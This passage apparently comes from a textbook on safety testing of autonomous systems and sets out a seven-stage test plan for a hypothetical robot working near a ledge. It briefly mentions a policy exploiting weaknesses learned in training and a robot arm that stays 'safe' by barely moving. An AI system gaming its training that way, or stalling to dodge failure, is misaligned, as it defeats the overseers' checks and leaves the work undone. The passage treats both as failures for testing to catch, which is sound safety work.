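More recent work tries to get more information from each test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines a Driver Licensing Test with a Driving Intelligence Test. The researchers ran experiments in simulation and on Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan, and demonstrated three safety-critical cases that the Driving Intelligence Test had found.

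### A test plan for the ledge robot

Suppose developers want the ledge robot to drive at up to 4 m/s on a floor that is sometimes wet and where people sometimes sit. Its filter always assumes the wet-floor braking rate of 1 m/s², and a camera-based detector looks for people and obstacles. Before the first test stage, the developers stop changing the policy, filter and detector, and write down what counts as a pass. If they change anything later, they go back to the earliest stage the change affects.

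| Stage | What the testers check | Source | Result that stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurements | Braking on dry and wet floors, and the accuracy of the speed and position sensors | Fresh measurements for the hazard model | Braking below 1 m/s², or a sensor error larger than the filter's margin |
| 2. Boundary | The filter's decisions across all positions and speeds | Hazard model | One unrecoverable state classified as safe |
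| 3. Detector | 299 new hazards of each kind, plus safe scenes | Labelled hazard data | One miss, or false alarms in more than 5% of safe scenes |
| 4. Simulator | 60 real runs towards a painted line, each repeated in the simulator | Recorded runs | A real stop closer to the line than the simulated one by more than the margin |
| 5. Agent in the simulator | 30,000 varied runs, plus a deliberate search for failures | Simulator that uses the hazard model | One crossing of the boundary, or more than 5% of runs unfinished |
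| 6. Agent on a real floor | 300 runs towards the painted line | Position sensors on the floor | One crossing |
| 7. Agent at the ledge | Normal work, with a safety rope | Live overseer | One intervention without which the robot would have fallen |

The second stage is quick because steps of 10 cm and 0.1 m/s give only 4,141 combinations to check. But between 3.9 and 4 m/s the wet-floor boundary moves by about 40 cm, so the program should add points near it.

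In the third stage, testers can place a dummy on the floor in different positions, clothes and lighting. At two minutes per scene, 299 scenes take about 10 hours. Two people who did not label the training data should label the scenes independently. Generated images can add scenes that are hard to stage, such as a child running across the floor, as long as the testers rebuild a sample of them with props. If the detector misses a hazard and the developers correct the detector, they need 299 new hazards for the next test.

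The fourth stage comes before the large simulated test because it shows whether that test's results will be meaningful. Measuring where the robot stops gives much more information than recording only whether it stopped in time. If the simulator's stopping positions are unrelated to the real ones, the developers have to fix the simulator before continuing.

In the fifth stage, the simulator randomly varies the floor's grip, the starting speed and people's positions. A separate program searches for conditions that make the robot fail, because random runs may miss a weakness that the policy learned to exploit in training. The limit on unfinished runs excludes a robot that is safe only because it hardly moves, like the stalled robot arm in the vase task of Cao and Bansal. A pass shows a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in the simulator.

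The 300 clean runs in the sixth stage show only that the real failure rate is below 1 percent. A robot that makes 100 runs a day could still fall about once a day at that rate. The claim of a much lower rate therefore depends on the earlier stages, and the real runs mainly help reveal hazards that the model and the simulator left out.

In the last stage, a stop button is not enough. On a wet floor at 4 m/s, the robot needs 8 m to stop and covers another 2 m while the overseer reacts, so the overseer would have to press the button at the starting line. At 2 m/s, pressing it at the 7 m mark is early enough. The robot therefore starts at 2 m/s and stays attached throughout to a rope too short to let it go over the edge. After each intervention, the testers replay the run in the simulator without the intervention to see whether the robot would have stopped by itself.

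Testing continues after release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring whether cars still meet the standards the company used to approve them. The ledge robot can similarly compare its actual braking rate with the assumed rate every time it brakes. If the actual rate falls below 1 m/s², the robot should stop operating until engineers have repeated the measurements from the first stage.
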